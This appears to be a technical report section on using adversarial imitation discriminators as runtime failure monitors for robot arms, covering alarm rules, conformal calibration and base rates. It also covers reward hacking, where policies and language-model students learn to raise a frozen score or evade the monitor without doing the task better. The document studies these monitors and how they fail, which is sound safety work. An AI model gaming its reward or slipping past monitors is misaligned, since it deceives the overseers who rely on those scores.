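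Bastola and colleagues also avoid assuming that the expert is perfect when they learn TRAP's reward. They add different amounts of noise to the expert policy, rank the resulting drives from worst to best, and train the reward to give higher totals to the better ones. This is useful if noise reliably makes driving worse. But the least noisy drives still contain all of the expert's habits. An arm trained this way could learn that it is best to release blocks from high up, as the operator usually does, because noise would only make the releases less regular. Inspecting the blocks for chips would reveal the problem, no matter how often the operator releases them from that height.

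## Setting an alarm rule and measuring its errors

A discriminator produces a new score at every step, perhaps ten times a second, so an engineer who wants an alarm needs a rule for when a series of scores is bad enough to stop the arm. Two rules can have very different error rates on the same scores.

### Minima, means, sums and runs

The simplest rule stops the arm at the first step whose score falls below a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses this rule to decide when to halt a language model's output or pass it to a human. A single score below the threshold sets off the alarm, so whether an episode triggers it depends only on the episode's lowest score. The table compares this minimum with two alternatives on three made-up ten-step episodes.

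| Episode | D over the ten steps | Minimum | Mean | Longest run below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with one blurred camera frame | 0.1 once, otherwise 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Block dropped halfway | 0.8 five times, then 0.2 five times | 0.2 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Grip too loose throughout | 0.45 every time | 0.45 | 0.45 | 10 |

The successful episode ranks worst by its minimum score, but correctly by its mean or its longest run. However, a mean over the whole episode so far reacts more slowly the longer the arm has been working. Suppose the alarm goes off when the mean falls below 0.6. If the arm drops the block after five good steps, the alarm goes off on the third low score. If it drops the block after 50 good steps, the alarm goes off on the 26th. A mean over only the last five steps falls below 0.6 on the second low score in either case.

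Some monitors sum the scores over an episode instead. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) measure how much a robot's planned actions change from one moment to the next, and add up these changes. They argue that the sum can catch an arm that jitters slightly all the time, or one that changes its plan more often than usual, even if no single step looks alarming.

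*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) compared sums with averages over a sliding window while developing a monitor called FIPER. Sums sometimes improved accuracy, but the alarms came much later. Sums also worked much better on tasks where failed episodes lasted far longer than successful ones, so the researchers concluded that they detect failures mostly through episode length. Using only the latest step raised an alarm on most of the successful episodes. A short window was the best compromise between late alarms and false ones.

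AIRL-S and Symphony also use the worst score in a stretch of behavior, but they choose between candidates after the stretch ends, so a late score does little harm.

### How episode length distorts the score

Summing rewards over an episode causes a further problem with GAIL, because each of the usual rewards has a fixed sign. −ln(1 − D) is never negative, and ln D is never positive. In the robot benchmark described earlier, successes took a median of 13 planning steps and failures took 28. For episodes of these lengths, a discriminator that has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 at every step gives the following sums:

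| Quantity summed | 13-step success | 28-step failure | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | 9.0 | 19.4 | The failure |
| ln D | −9.0 | −19.4 | The success |
| Logit | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Episode length alone separates the two groups in that benchmark, so the sum of ln D would have an AUC of 1 even with this discriminator.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* shows that the bias persists even with an ideal discriminator. In its example, the expert moves from a start state to a second state and then to the goal. Another policy returns from the second state to the start once before finishing. The ideal D is 0.5 for the first move, 2/3 for the last and 0 for the move backwards, so the rewards −ln(1 − D) are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. The expert's two moves total 1.79, while the detour's four moves total 2.48, even though the move backwards has the worst possible score. Averaging per step ranks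 the expert higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.62 for the detour.

The same paper also trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The agent reached about a third of the expert's return, because under a constant positive reward its total reward grows the longer it stays upright. On a task like this, an engineer who summed the rewards might believe that the discriminator could tell good hopping from bad, when the sum depended only on how many steps the episode lasted.

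*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that, on other tasks, agents with positive GAIL rewards always ran to the time limit without learning the task. Negative rewards worked when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When episodes could end in other ways, these agents tended to end them early without succeeding.

The logit avoids this built-in preference because it can be positive or negative and is symmetric around zero, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out. But its average may not be zero. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the policy's behavior from the expert's, so most of the policy's logits are negative and longer episodes get lower sums.

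Minimum scores and runs of low scores also depend on episode length. If each step of acceptable behavior has an independent 0.1% chance of scoring below the threshold, a 13-step episode has a 1.3% chance of a false alarm and a 1,000-step episode has a 63% chance. An engineer should therefore set the threshold using whole episodes of realistic length.

Elapsed time can still be useful. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of early warnings in robot failure detection, treats it as legitimate information for a monitor and distinguishes this from an evaluation that leaks the outcome through episode length. An arm that has been reaching for a block for twice the usual time probably needs help. But a clock alone can detect that, so the discriminator is worth keeping only if it beats a simple time limit, such as one that 95% of successful episodes meet.

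### FIRE's test of a discriminator as an alarm

*Fighting Failures with FIRE*, which Ablett, Marić and Kelly published in August 2020, is the most direct test of a GAIL-style discriminator as a runtime alarm. The policies learn by behavioral cloning, and the discriminator is used only to predict failures. It learns to distinguish the expert's data from everything the policy has done so far.

FIRE raises an alarm when D has been below 0.5 for β steps in a row, with β starting at 20. The robot then stops and asks a human whether it was about to fail. If so, the human steers the arm to a better position, and FIRE adds the correction to the expert data. If the alarm was false, β rises by 1, which makes the monitor less sensitive. If the human has to step in because the alarm missed a failure, β falls by 3.

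These adjustments cancel out when there are three false alarms for every missed failure. They therefore control the ratio between the two kinds of error, but not the rate of either one. As the policy improves, there are fewer failures to miss, so β tends to rise and the alarm gets slower.

The researchers tested FIRE on three simulated robot-arm tasks: pushing one block up to another, placing a cylinder on a coaster, and picking up a long block at any angle and putting it on a plate. The discriminator received the positions of the gripper and objects directly, which is easier than working from camera images. At three points during each training run, the researchers ran the current policy for 200 uninterrupted episodes, then varied β to draw an ROC curve. They compared FIRE with an ensemble of ten policies trained on the same expert data, which raised an alarm when the policies' actions differed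 too much.

The discriminator predicted failures better than chance in most of the nine comparisons, but the ensemble beat it in some. An alarm that went off when either method did was usually a reasonable choice. More training data did not consistently improve the discriminator's predictions, perhaps because the policy was changing too.

FIRE trained policies that succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three tasks after at most 50 minutes of running time. But the human also corrected failures that the alarm missed, so this result is better evidence that the corrections helped than that the alarm did.

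The researchers compared the average scores of successful and failed episodes to find values of β that should be right more often than not. The bigger problem for a safety monitor is delay. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds.

| Task | Smallest useful β | Minimum delay | Episode limit | Last step at which a long enough run can start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 30 steps | 3 s | 70 steps | 41 |
| Cylinder on coaster | 35 steps | 3.5 s | 70 steps | 36 |
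| Long block on plate | 50 steps | 5 s | 80 steps | 31 |

In the last task, if the score first falls below 0.5 after step 31, the alarm can't go off before the episode ends. The researchers acknowledge the lag and recommend the method only for slow tasks, but even in a slow task, a block dropped from 30 cm reaches the floor in a quarter of a second.

FIRE needed such long runs, which suggests that good episodes contained long stretches of low scores. If each step of a good episode instead had an independent 50% chance of D falling below 0.5, a run of 30 would occur in only about one 70-step episode in 50 million, and a much smaller β would be safe.

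### What a threshold of 0.5 means

*Fighting Failures with FIRE* justifies the threshold by assuming an optimal discriminator. If the policy has matched the expert, D is 0.5 for the expert's actions. If it hasn't, the paper argues, D is at least 0.5 for the expert's action in every state, so a score below 0.5 indicates a failure.

The second step doesn't follow from the formula for the ideal score, ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π). Harmless behavior can score below 0.5, as the gentle grasp from the left did, and harmful behavior can score above 0.5, as C did against the late policy.

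The formula guarantees that the ideal score averages at least 0.5 over the expert's behavior and at most 0.5 over the policy's. For the early policy in the three-behavior table, the two averages are 0.60 and 0.40. But the policy's average includes its successes, and the formula doesn't guarantee that those score above 0.5.

A well-trained policy makes the threshold even less reliable, because its ideal scores are nearly all close to 0.5, so small discriminator errors determine which side of the threshold a movement falls on. FIRE also adds the last step of every successful episode to the expert data, which raises scores near the goal for a reason not covered by the argument. In the paper, the threshold is called intuitive but "somewhat arbitrary". Choosing a threshold from episodes with known outcomes is safer.

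### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to set the threshold using successful episodes alone. It limits the false alarm rate whatever the distribution of the scores. For the arm, it would work like this:

1. Run the policy that the monitor will watch, and collect M successful episodes that played no part in training the discriminator.
2. Find the most alarming value in each episode under the chosen rule, such as the lowest five-step average of D.
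3. Sort these M values from least to most alarming. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate δ, and take the value at position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 50 successes and δ at 5%, the position is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49. A new success can trigger a false alarm only if it is more alarming than the 49th value, meaning it is one of the two most alarming of the 51 episodes. If the new episode comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 51 ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/51, or 3.9%. This limit applies to the whole episode because step 2 uses each episode's worst moment.

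The episodes in step 1 should come from the policy, not the operator. The discriminator has learned to score the operator's behavior highly, so a threshold based on demonstrations could reject many of the policy's successes.

A small calibration set can't support a strict limit. With ten successes and δ at 5%, the formula requires the 11th value out of ten, which doesn't exist. The lowest achievable limit with ten successes is 1/11, or 9.1%. A 5% limit needs at least 19 successes, and a 1% limit needs at least 99. Römer and colleagues had ten successes for each of their two real-robot tasks and averaged their results over limits from 1% to 10%. By this formula, only the 10% limit was achievable on those tasks.

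The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 50 successes, the resulting threshold has about a 28% chance of an actual false alarm rate above 5%, and about a 3% chance of one above 10%.

Calibration limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect failures. If the engineer replaced the discriminator with a random number generator, calibration would still keep false alarms below 5%, but the monitor would catch under 5% of the failures. Guaranteeing a detection rate would require examples of failures, and the guarantee would hold only for similar failures.

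Finally, calibration assumes that conditions stay the same. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) examines detectors of attacks on industrial control systems, with thresholds set to flag 0.5% of normal data. In the test, one detector flagged 2.19% of normal data, over four times the intended rate, and caught 72.1% of the attack data. Another flagged only 0.51% of normal data but caught just 38.4% of the attack data.

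Xu and colleagues had a worse version of this problem with real robots. They calibrated their monitors on familiar conditions, then started one task with a crumpled towel and another with a towel of a new color. Some of the monitors flagged nearly every episode, including the successes. Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but an engineer can do that only after noticing the change.

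### Changing the threshold without changing the score

A single threshold can be too strict in one phase of a task and too loose in another. If the arm's scores are always lower while it approaches the block, a threshold low enough to allow for the approach may miss a bad release. Xu and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary with time. They use half the successful episodes to find the average score at each step, and the other half to find how far a successful episode tends to stray from that average at its worst moment. These define a band, and the alarm goes off when the score leaves the band in the direction that suggests failure.

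Römer and colleagues tried three kinds of threshold with FIPER's scores. The third treats each step separately, so its limit on false alarms applies to a single step and not to the whole episode.

| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarm rate | Average detection time, as a share of the episode limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, conformal | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Band over time, conformal | 72% | 16% | 47% |
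| Separate limit for each step | 92% | 35% | 30% |

FIPER's best-known figures come from the third row, which has no conformal guarantee. The first two rows have one, but their false alarm rates are well above the 1% to 10% the researchers targeted, probably because most of the test episodes involved changed objects or starting positions.

FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores cross their thresholds. When either score could trigger the alarm, using the limits in the third row, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successes. FIRE used this more sensitive rule, letting either its discriminator or the ensemble raise the alarm. If two monitors each have a false alarm rate of 5%, the pair can have a rate of up to 10% when either can raise the alarm, but at most 5% when both must raise it.

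### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose the arm fails in 2% of episodes, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 episodes:

- The arm fails 20 times, and the monitor catches 18 of these failures.
- The arm succeeds 980 times, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 49 of these episodes.

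Of the 67 alarms, 18 are true, or about 27%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 1.8%. With FIPER's detection rate of 92% and false alarm rate of 35%, about 5% of alarms would be true. The results of FIPER's own tests look more favorable because failures were common in them. In one simulated task, for example, the policy failed in 40% of episodes even under familiar conditions.

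Whether it is good enough for 27% of alarms to be true depends on the consequences of the errors. If checking an alarm takes one minute and cleaning up after a failure takes 30, the 67 checks take just over an hour and save nine hours of cleanup. But a person who has to judge the alarms may stop taking them seriously. A second check can help, such as the filter that Rolland and colleagues use to discard harmless anomalies. If such a filter removed 80% of the false alarms and 5% of the true ones, about 64% of the remaining alarms would be true.

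Rare failures also make a monitor hard to test. At a 2% failure rate, it takes about 500 episodes to get ten failures. If the monitor catches nine of the ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 55% to almost 100%. False alarms are easier to measure, but 20 successful episodes without a false alarm are still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 14%.

Tests on real robots are often small. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests monitors that use features inside the policy's network. On a stove task, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successes. Its AUC was 0.84, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. The alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the attempt, which is encouraging, but 19 attempts are too few to establish a dependable error rate.

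An engineer can make better use of limited robot time by deliberately causing failures, for example with slippery blocks, and measuring the detection rate on those. The false alarm rate should be measured during ordinary work. The engineer can then combine the two rates with the expected share of failures, as in the example above. The measured detection rate will be too high if the staged failures are easier to spot than natural ones.

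### Monitors built for the purpose

Several newer monitors were designed specifically to detect failures, so they are the natural baselines for a discriminator left over from training. Two from 2025, FAIL-Detect (Xu and colleagues) and FIPER (Römer and colleagues), need no examples of failure.

FAIL-Detect's best score uses a model that converts observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. If a new observation turns into an unlikely noise value, it is probably unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues compared this score with eight others using balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successes that pass without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. When the best FAIL-Detect score is picked separately for each setting, balanced accuracy averages about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. An engineer who had to choose one score in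 advance would probably do somewhat worse.

FIPER checks whether the robot's observations are unfamiliar and whether its policy's choice of action is uncertain. For the first check, one neural network with fixed random weights processes each observation, and a second network learns to reproduce its output on successful episodes. The two outputs usually differ more on unfamiliar observations. The second check samples many possible actions from the policy and measures how widely they spread. FIPER's balanced accuracy over five tasks was 78%, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's best score and 68% for the method of Agia and colleagues.

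Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, use failures as well as successes. They build a simulation of the workspace from photographs and run about 500 episodes per task in it, about 40% of which fail. A safety margin combines how visible, recognizable and graspable the object is at each moment. The monitor learns to predict the lowest margin the arm will reach in the rest of the episode, and steps in when the prediction falls below zero. It can therefore react to a state that looks safe now but usually leads to an unsafe one.

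| Monitor | Trains on failures? | Reported balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | No | 76% in simulation, 74% on real robots |
| FIPER | No | 78% over five tasks |
| TAIL-Safe | Yes | 99%, for single steps in simulation |

The tasks differ, so the table isn't a ranking. TAIL-Safe's figure comes from a single candy-picking task with objects moved by at most 5 cm and turned by at most 30 degrees. Ahmed and Begum call the test data held out, but they report the same error rates for a set of 270 episodes whose size and split match the set used to train part of the monitor. They also give the warning time as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. An operator could do little in either time, although TAIL-Safe's automatic correction might be fast enough. With the correction on, the robot succeeded in all 100 real attempts, compared with 20% to 25% without it.

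None of the three projects compared its monitor with an adversarial imitation discriminator. Xu and colleagues list two "one-class discriminators", but these learn only from successful data, not by telling it apart from a policy's behavior. FIRE's only baseline was the ensemble, which may be a weak one. In Ahmed and Begum's test, an ensemble of five policies had an AUC of 0.525, barely better than guessing, because the five tended to agree on the same wrong action.

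The closest comparison is another of Ahmed and Begum's baselines, a classifier trained with the same cross-entropy loss as GAIL's discriminator. It had an AUC of 0.987. But it was trained on labels for whether each step was safe, so the result supports using outcome labels, not reusing a GAIL discriminator.

An engineer could run the missing comparison with little extra work, because FIPER's pair of networks for spotting unfamiliar observations can train on the same few dozen successes that calibrate the alarm. The engineer would give the networks' score and the discriminator's score the same window and the same false alarm limit, then count how many failures each catches by a given time. If the discriminator doesn't catch more, the engineer has little reason to prefer it.

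## Checking the score after a policy has been optimized against it

A discriminator that beats a purpose-built monitor in a fair test may still fail once a policy has trained on its score, because the policy has learned throughout training to raise the score that is supposed to reveal its faults.

### Faults that survive training

Suppose the arm fails in 10% of its early episodes. In 8% of episodes it makes a mistake that the discriminator scores low, such as missing the block. In the other 2% it squeezes the block too hard, which the discriminator can't detect because its inputs don't include grip force. An alarm triggered by low scores would catch 80% of these failures.

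Training then discourages only the mistakes that lower the score. If those mistakes fall from 8% of episodes to 0.4%, and the squeezing, which doesn't lower the score, stays at 2%, the arm fails much less often, but the alarm catches only a sixth of the failures. An engineer who measured the detection rate on early episodes would still believe it was 80%.

A fault that raises the score is worse, because training will make it more common. A hard squeeze would be such a fault if it also held the block steadier and the discriminator favored steady blocks.

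Some systems build the policy and the discriminator from the same network, which makes shared blind spots more likely. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts the discriminator as a copy of the policy, with an extra output for the score. Cai and colleagues use a single language model as both policy and critic. Sharing did not measurably harm training. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 41.3% with one model and 39.4% with two, a difference within the margin of error. But the critic probably also misses distinctions that the policy's network represents badly.

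How much this matters depends on how the engineer reuses the discriminator.

| Use | Did the policy train on this score? | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring an unrelated policy | No | The negative samples may not include this policy's mistakes |
| Monitoring the policy trained with the discriminator | Yes, while the discriminator was changing too | The remaining faults are mostly ones that never lowered the score |
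| Training a policy further against the frozen discriminator | Yes, with nothing to correct the score | The policy can find bad behavior that scores well |

FIRE's policies never trained on the discriminator's score, so its results are weak evidence about how well a discriminator monitors a policy that did.

### Frozen and updated discriminators

Chi and colleagues tested what happens when a policy is trained against a frozen discriminator. Like Ma and colleagues, they used GPT-5 Chat as the teacher, with the same kind of student. They first trained the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data. Then they held the student fixed and trained a discriminator for two passes to score the teacher's answers above the student's. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the student using its score as the reward.

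When Chi and colleagues trained the student against a fixed discriminator, the student began reward hacking after about 300 steps, which means it raised its reward without doing the task better. Its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test set. When they updated the discriminator alongside the student, they saw no reward hacking over thousands of steps.

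Updating the discriminator may not have fully removed the preference for length. On the same test set, three students trained with updated discriminators averaged 414 to 439 tokens per answer, compared with 322 to 345 before training. The researchers also considered length when choosing which checkpoint to report, so the published models may show less length growth than the runs they came from.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* makes a similar comparison and also measures the discriminator. Its discriminator scores each response on eight features: helpfulness, harmlessness, five topic proportions and length. The expert demonstrations averaged 532 tokens.

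| Measure | Frozen discriminator | Updated discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length by the end | 1,480 tokens | About 648 tokens |
| AUC, expert responses against the policy's | 0.076 | About 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

An AUC of 0.076 means the policy's response outscored the expert's in about 92% of comparisons. An alarm based on the frozen score would flag almost nothing this policy wrote. The updated discriminator didn't consistently score the policy's responses higher, but it barely distinguished them from the expert's. Neither AUC measures how well the score ranks the policy's own good and bad responses, which an engineer would have to test separately.

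The frozen discriminator had learned to score longer responses as more expert-like, so its score could keep rising as the policy wrote more. When the researchers removed length from the features, the win rate was 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with an updated one, so freezing did little harm. Freezing seems most dangerous when the score rises with something the policy can keep increasing.

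Updating the reward model during training is not always enough, either. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator against a reward model that was repeatedly refitted on the generator's latest output. The share of videos with clear motion first rose from 68% to between 84% and 90%, depending on the learning rate. It then fell to between 17% and 19% as the generator learned to make nearly static videos.

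In the stable version, the generator's training stopped pushing a video's score up once it matched the score of a real video for the same prompt. The training also kept the generated video's internal features close to those of the real one. A similar cap on the score might help in imitation learning, since a policy gains nothing by scoring as more expert-like than the expert.

Su and colleagues also warn that a discriminator trained only on real and generated videos learns "realness", possibly from flaws that no viewer would notice. They add low-quality real videos to the negatives, so the score also has to rank real videos by quality. For the arm, the equivalent negatives would be the operator's own failed attempts. The idea is sensible, but their main comparisons don't isolate the effect of adding these videos.

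In *LVRPO* (2026), an image-generation project, training against a frozen reward model stayed stable. When the reward model was updated, the policy found checkerboard patterns within 1,500 steps that scored higher than natural images. Updates protect a score only if they correct the errors that the policy is exploiting. The updated model was not an adversarial discriminator, which would have trained on the checkerboard patterns as negatives.

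Using a frozen score to choose among candidates also optimizes against it, even if nobody retrains the policy. AIRL-S, for example, chooses among 64 solutions. If 1% of candidates had a fault that earned them the top score, picking the highest-scoring of 64 would return a faulty one 47% of the time. So an error rate measured on ordinary outputs doesn't apply to outputs selected using the score.

### When the critic can only guess

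Cai and colleagues first considered a critic that classifies a single answer as written by an expert or by the policy. As the policy's answers become more like the expert's, they get harder to classify, and if the policy matches the expert perfectly, the critic does no better than chance. The reward it gives the policy is then noisy and carries little information, and the researchers saw training become unstable.

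The remedy is to show the critic two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy, and allow it to call a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the critic received a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong pick. Its expected reward was therefore higher for a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly was below 55%. The policy received 1 when the critic picked its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie, so it still got a steady reward when the two answers were equally good.

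After about 150 steps, the critic labeled roughly 70% of comparisons as ties. The smallest model solved 41.3% of the mathematics problems with the full method, 38.6% without ties and 36.9% without paired answers. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain from ties alone is uncertain.

A runtime monitor can't easily use this remedy because it has no expert answer to the question the policy is working on. If an expert answer were available, the system could use it instead of the policy's. A tie is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the two answers are equally good or that the critic can't distinguish them. When Cai and colleagues stopped the critic from reasoning before its verdict, it labeled every pair a tie.

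The critic still carried useful information about the policy's answers. When it was used to choose among 16 answers in a knockout tournament, the largest model's accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. But the tournament again tests choosing between candidates, which is easier than raising an alarm.

### Reducing reward hacking in music

A discriminator can be a poor monitor and still be valuable in training. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to play chords along with a live melody. Most of its reward came from models that scored how well the chords fit the melody. The policy learned to exploit these models by repeating a few safe chords, which one musician in the study called "a little boring".

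The researchers then added a discriminator trained to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs, and included its score in the reward. In the table, harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and diversity is roughly the number of distinct patterns in the output.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
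| With the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The gain in diversity persisted across three training runs of each version. Twelve experienced musicians also rated the new system above an older one for speed of adaptation and their sense of control. The older system differed in other ways, including its training data, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the table that the discriminator helped.

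The discriminator in the same project received only the chords, so a monitor built from it could not detect chords that clashed with the melody. It also failed to keep the policy's output valid. When Wu and colleagues removed a set of simple rule-based penalties, the policy began producing sequences that broke the basic format for writing chords, even though the discriminator was still training against it. Restoring a single penalty for invalid output fixed this.

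### Why a changing score is hard to calibrate

An alarm threshold is valid only for one version of the discriminator and one version of the policy. Updating either one breaks the conformal guarantee, and the score of an unchanged movement can cross the threshold as the policy makes that movement more or less often.

Recalibrating after every discriminator update would take many successful episodes. Each new threshold with a 1% limit on false alarms needs at least 99. Wu and colleagues updated their discriminator only 67 times during 1,000 policy updates, but recalibrating each time would still have taken more than 6,600. A new threshold also can't correct a changed ranking. Cai and colleagues report that their critic may give higher scores to very different answers at different points in training.

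If the policy has finished training, the engineer can freeze the policy and the discriminator and calibrate the threshold once on fresh episodes. That works until someone trains the policy again. If the frozen score is used as the reward, the policy may learn to exploit it, as Chi and colleagues saw, while updating the discriminator makes the old threshold invalid.

It is better to monitor with a separate model whose score never enters the reward. This model could train on the same demonstrations and on stored failures, but with different inputs and starting weights. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for an outside check. In counseling and creative writing, training on a reward model alone kept raising its score, but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. A separate language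 model then read the policy's outputs, identified bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor, and wrote penalties for them. This allowed longer training and gave better results. But those penalties became part of the reward, so the policy could in principle learn to evade them as well, which is why at least one check should stay out of training altogether.

The engineer should also inspect the highest-scoring episodes, because faulty behavior that earns a high score will appear there and won't trigger an alarm. If the score keeps rising across checkpoints while an independent measure of success stays flat or falls, the policy has probably begun to exploit the score.

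### Is a policy safe if no discriminator can tell it from a safe expert?

A more optimistic argument is that a policy must be safe if the expert never does anything dangerous and no discriminator can tell the policy from the expert. If the policy did something dangerous, a discriminator could use that act to tell them apart.

With an ideal discriminator and unlimited data, the argument is valid for the situations tested. A score of 0.5 everywhere means that the policy does everything exactly as often as the expert does, so if the expert never does anything dangerous, neither does the policy. But a real test can only show that the policy and the expert are nearly indistinguishable.

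Suppose the policy commits a harmful act once in 10,000 steps and otherwise behaves just like the expert. On balanced data, the best classifier labels the harmful act as the policy's and everything else as the expert's. It classifies every expert step correctly but only about one in 10,000 of the policy's steps, so its accuracy is (1 + 0.0001) / 2, or 0.50005. That difference from 0.5 would reach two standard errors only after about 400 million test steps. Yet a robot arm that takes ten steps a second would commit the act about every 17 minutes.

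An ideal discriminator would still catch every harmful act here without false alarms, because it would score the harmful act 0 and everything else just above 0.5. Accuracy near 50% therefore doesn't prove that a discriminator is useless as a monitor or that the policy is safe.

A trained discriminator has far less information about the act. In 10,000 of the policy's steps, the act would appear once on average, and there is a 37% chance that it wouldn't appear at all. With 256 policy steps in each batch, it would appear in about one batch in 39. Learning to score it correctly would lower the average loss by only about 0.00003, from 0.693. A small accidental difference between the two data sets could easily influence the weights more.

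Scoring whole episodes makes the difference easier to find. An episode of 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance of containing the act, which raises the best possible accuracy to 54.8%. About 440 test episodes would then be enough to put that accuracy two standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, although the network would have to learn to spot one bad step among 1,000. If the engineer already knows what the act looks like, staging it in simulation and adding the examples to the negatives is simpler. If staged examples are 1% of 10,000 negatives, the discriminator trains on 100 examples of the act instead of about one.

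The argument also depends on which discriminators were used in the test. The squares and products in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* make its discriminator less limited, but it still outputs 0.5 everywhere if the averages of those terms match too. Suppose such a discriminator sees only the height at which the arm releases the block. The operator releases it at 1 cm half the time and at 3 cm the other half, while the policy releases it at 1.9 cm 99% of the time and at about 12 cm the remaining 1%. The average height and the average squared height are the same for both, so this discriminator scores every release at 0.5, including the one from 12 cm. A more flexible discriminator could immediately distinguish the policy from the operator.

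Finally, the test covers only the situations it includes. A policy could match the operator in every recorded setting and still do something dangerous when a child reaches across the tray, if no child ever did so during training. Giving the discriminator access to the policy's internal computations would strengthen the argument, because the discriminator might then detect a dangerous plan before the policy acts on it. But positive examples would be hard to obtain, because recordings of a human operator contain no matching internal data.
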